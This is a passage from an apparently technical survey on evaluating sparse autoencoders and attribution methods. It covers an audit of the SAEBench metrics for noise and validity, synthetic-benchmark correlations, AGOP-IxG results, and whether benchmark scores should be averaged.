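With 10 latents removed, which is the standard setting, TPP's minimum reliable difference is larger than its average score.

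Averaging several runs helps. With three runs per SAE, the minimum falls to about 2.3s, or 0.048 in the example, so a gap of 0.05 would just be enough. With five runs, it falls to about 1.5s, or 0.031. (The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, but these figures leave out the √2 in its own formula.)

These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs. A claim that one *design* is better also has to allow for differences between training runs. Chanin trained four similar versions of Matryoshka three times each and calculated 34 scores for every SAE. The choice of version accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of the scores. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes and one came from RAVEL. On SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed, a different version scored best in each of the three sets of training runs. If the best version in each set were picked at random, all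 three would differ 38% of the time, so these results give no reason to prefer any version.

### Scores that fall during training

A precise measure can still be wrong, so Chanin repeatedly scored four SAEs (two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka) as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens of text, expecting a good measure to rise. Scores for reconstruction, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement all improved throughout training.

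With 10 latents removed, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens used to fit these slopes, those rates amount to drops of about 0.09 and 0.05, both larger than the 0.031 that noise could explain. With 10 latents removed, TPP rose for all four SAEs, but with 50 or more removed, it fell for all four.

Training rewards reconstruction, and an SAE could get better at that while separating concepts less cleanly, so a falling score doesn't prove that a measure is faulty. Similarly, when Karvonen and colleagues made SAEs larger, reconstruction improved and SCR got worse for most designs, perhaps because general latents had split into narrower ones. But this explanation doesn't account for TPP's results. Its scores at 10 and 50 are supposed to measure the same quality, but one indicates that training improved it and the other indicates that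 it didn't.

### Correlation with known quality

The audit's third test used SynthSAEBench, where the quality of each SAE is known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one built from the true features. Chanin built artificial versions of the sparse probing, SCR and TPP tasks so that these metrics could run on this data. Automated interpretability and RAVEL could not run on it because they need real text and facts.

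Each SAE had only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The rarer features served as a control, since a good measure shouldn't depend on features that the SAE doesn't represent. The table shows rank correlations with MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. The columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 removed latents in TPP and SCR.

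| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked quality fairly well. At its standard setting, TPP did not correlate with quality on the features it should measure, and it tracked quality better on the control features at every setting. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some kind of mixing between features. SCR looked acceptable with 10 latents removed, but even then the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score worse.

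SCR's fixed number of removals may explain this, although the audit didn't test it. In a perfect SAE, one or two latents hold the irrelevant trait, so removing them is enough and removing eight more can only do harm. In a worse SAE, the trait is spread over many latents, so removing more helps. Removing 500 latents deletes an eighth of the SAE, often including latents that the classifier needs.

SCR and TPP also use only two datasets each, and their scores depend on how the internal classifiers are trained. Raising the classifiers' training batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54 when the control SAEs were included.

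Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, and found sae-probes to be the most reliable measure apart from reconstruction, probably partly because it uses so many tasks. If the noise in each task were independent, averaging 113 tasks instead of 5 would cut the noise by a factor of nearly five. But Chanin didn't run sae-probes on the synthetic data, so the evidence that it tracks known quality comes from ordinary sparse probing.

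The sae-probes score does not test whether latents have the right decoder directions. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions in an SAE for Gemma, so that each latent had the wrong one, the score stayed at 0.881. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed either, because all three measures depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Someone who wants to detect concepts can rely mainly on sae-probes, but someone who wants to edit the model's behaviour also needs a measure that tests the decoder, such as RAVEL.

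Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that such measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

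Even under this restriction, the SAEs could learn a great deal, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept unrelated to that value. When the directions were completely fixed, RAVEL scores fell to about 0.6, while sparse probing could still match the ordinary SAE. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on sparse probing alone, but weaker evidence against RAVEL.

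### Whether the measures agree

Chanin also compared how different measures ranked the same SAEs. For the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, which differed greatly, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. For the four similar versions of Matryoshka, it was 0.08, which is almost no agreement.

Low agreement could mean that the measures capture different qualities, in which case each ranking might be accurate for the quality it measures. But noise would also lower agreement when the true differences are small. Among the similar SAEs, sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents had a correlation of −0.4, although both are meant to measure the same thing, which suggests that noise is at least part of the cause. The figure of 0.44 may overstate the agreement between independent measures, because it counts several settings of the same measure separately.

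SAEBench can therefore help researchers choose between very different designs, but it is poor at measuring the effect of small adjustments, which is how most researchers try to improve SAEs. The audit also weakens the original case for Matryoshka, since two of its five wins were on SCR and TPP. It doesn't overturn that case, because the other three wins were on sparse probing, RAVEL and feature absorption, which the audit either found more reliable or didn't examine.

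### Whether a synthetic failure carries over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, and the synthetic data fits this assumption exactly, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is strong if the synthetic data is easier than real data in every respect, but it may be harder in some, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap. The benchmark's features overlap as much as they would in a model the size of Gemma that represented about a billion features.

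The argument is weaker for measures than for designs. A perfect SAE scores lower on SCR than 11 imperfect ones, which counts against the claim that SCR reflects the quality of SAEs in general, just as one hand-built network can refute a claim about all networks. But a narrower claim about SCR on real text could still be true. If SCR fails because it removes ten latents when one is enough, it may work better for a trait such as gender, which a language model might represent with many features.

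SCR's correlation with MCC also varied across Chanin's altered versions of the synthetic data. It was 0.90 when the strength of each feature varied more, but −0.10 when features were active 1.5 times as often. Chanin takes this as further evidence that SCR is unreliable. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and with five SAEs the rank correlation between two unrelated measures has a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance could explain much of the difference.

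The case against the two measures rests on synthetic and real data. TPP's noise and the falling scores during training both appeared in SAEs for a real language model. The synthetic correlations alone would have justified further tests on real models, but not a recommendation to stop using the measures.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, offer a compromise between synthetic and real tests. They chose a real task whose relevant concepts are known, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They used those concepts to compute supervised features, then compared SAEs with them. Two newer designs, Gated and TopK, were competitive with the supervised features at separating the concepts and controlling the model. An SAE can do well in this comparison with different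 features, as long as they are equally useful. However, the method works only for tasks that researchers already understand well.

### AGOP-IxG on synthetic and real data

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) provides a small comparison of the same kind for input attribution. It proposes a new method and tests it against four others, first on synthetic tables with known answers and then on real tables with ROAR, which removes features and retrains the model.

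AGOP-IxG adjusts gradient times input by using the network's typical behaviour. If gᵢ is the gradient for training example i, the method computes the matrix

M = average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training examples

and keeps only its stronger directions, which gives M_K. The score for feature j is then

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · (gM_K)ⱼ

where g is the gradient for the input being explained and x′ is the average input. This strengthens the parts of the gradient that are usually large and removes those that are usually small.

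Katakam created three synthetic tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. The table shows each method's average rank correlation with the correct scores. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's ROAR results, show the average accuracy of the retrained models as up to half of the features were removed (lower is better).

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction | Adult Income | Credit Default |
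|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 80.1% | 75.7% |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 78.8% | 76.7% |

AGOP-IxG came first on all three synthetic tasks, but last on Adult Income and third on Credit Default. Only its lead on the interaction task is clear. On the other two synthetic tasks, its lead over the next method was about the same as or smaller than the variation between the four random seeds.

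The methods also rank differently on the two real datasets (rank correlation −0.5), so there is no single "real" ranking for the synthetic one to match. The first- and last-ranked methods differed by 1.3 percentage points on Adult Income and 1.8 on Credit Default. These gaps are larger than the variation between seeds, but many gaps between neighbouring methods are not. Katakam reasonably concludes that no method dominates on the real data.

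According to the paper, the orders differ because the two tests measure different things. The synthetic scores evaluate each explanation separately, while ROAR evaluates one overall ranking made by averaging explanations across the training data. ROAR also has its usual problem with redundant features. On Adult Income, removing the 5 to 10% of features ranked most important raised accuracy for four of the five methods, from 81.5% to about 82%.

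A more serious problem is that the synthetic answers come from the rule that generated the labels, not from the trained network. Each answer is the rule's slope for a feature multiplied by that feature's distance from its average. Gradient times input does nearly the same calculation with the network's own slopes, so it would score almost perfectly if the network had learned the rule exactly. Its correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 therefore suggest that the networks learned something different. They fitted their training data perfectly, including random label errors, and may have used irrelevant features to do so.

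This is the blame problem again, and it favours AGOP-IxG. Suppose that a network's gradient for one input is (1, 2), that both features are one unit above average, and that M_K is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, because the network usually relies more on the first feature. Gradient times input gives 1 and 2, while AGOP-IxG gives 4 and 2, so it ranks the first feature higher even though the network is more sensitive to the second for this input. If the network's response to the second feature is an accident of training, AGOP-IxG matches the rule behind the data better than gradient times input does, but matches the network less well. Its success on the synthetic tasks is therefore good evidence that it can recover the rule, but weak evidence that it is faithful to the network.

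### Averages and profiles

The best method can depend on the score used, even on a single dataset. On Katakam's linear task, AGOP-IxG had the best rank correlation, but LIME was better at identifying the most important features (0.915 against 0.895). Benchmark designers often resolve such disagreements by averaging the scores, but the average can depend on choices unrelated to the methods.

The scores in this table are invented. Stability is a rank correlation between the explanations of similar inputs and ranges from −1 to 1. The rescaled version halves this correlation and adds ½, as FunnyBirds does with its single-deletion score, so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

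| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Average | Stability, rescaled | Average, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.725 |

B has the higher average with the original scores, but A does after rescaling, although A is more faithful and B more stable in both cases. Rescaling halves the gap in stability, so stability counts for less in the average. Adding a second stability measure with the same rescaled scores as the first would put B ahead again, at 0.77 to 0.73. A benchmark with several similar measures, such as SCR and TPP, gives extra weight to whatever those measures have in common.

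Karvonen and colleagues decided against an overall score for SAEBench because its measures have different scales and different amounts of noise, and users want different things, so any weights would be arbitrary. A profile that shows each score separately, with its minimum reliable difference, lets readers apply their own priorities. This is especially useful when one property is a requirement. For example, a lender that must give true reasons for rejections should first exclude methods below some level of faithfulness and then compare the rest on stability.

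An overall score is reasonable when the intended use determines the weight of each property. With the original scores in the table, A is better if faithfulness gets more than 60% of the weight, and B is better if it gets less. A team that cares three times as much about faithfulness as about stability can choose A. If one method is better on every property by more than the noise, it has the better overall score whatever the weights are.
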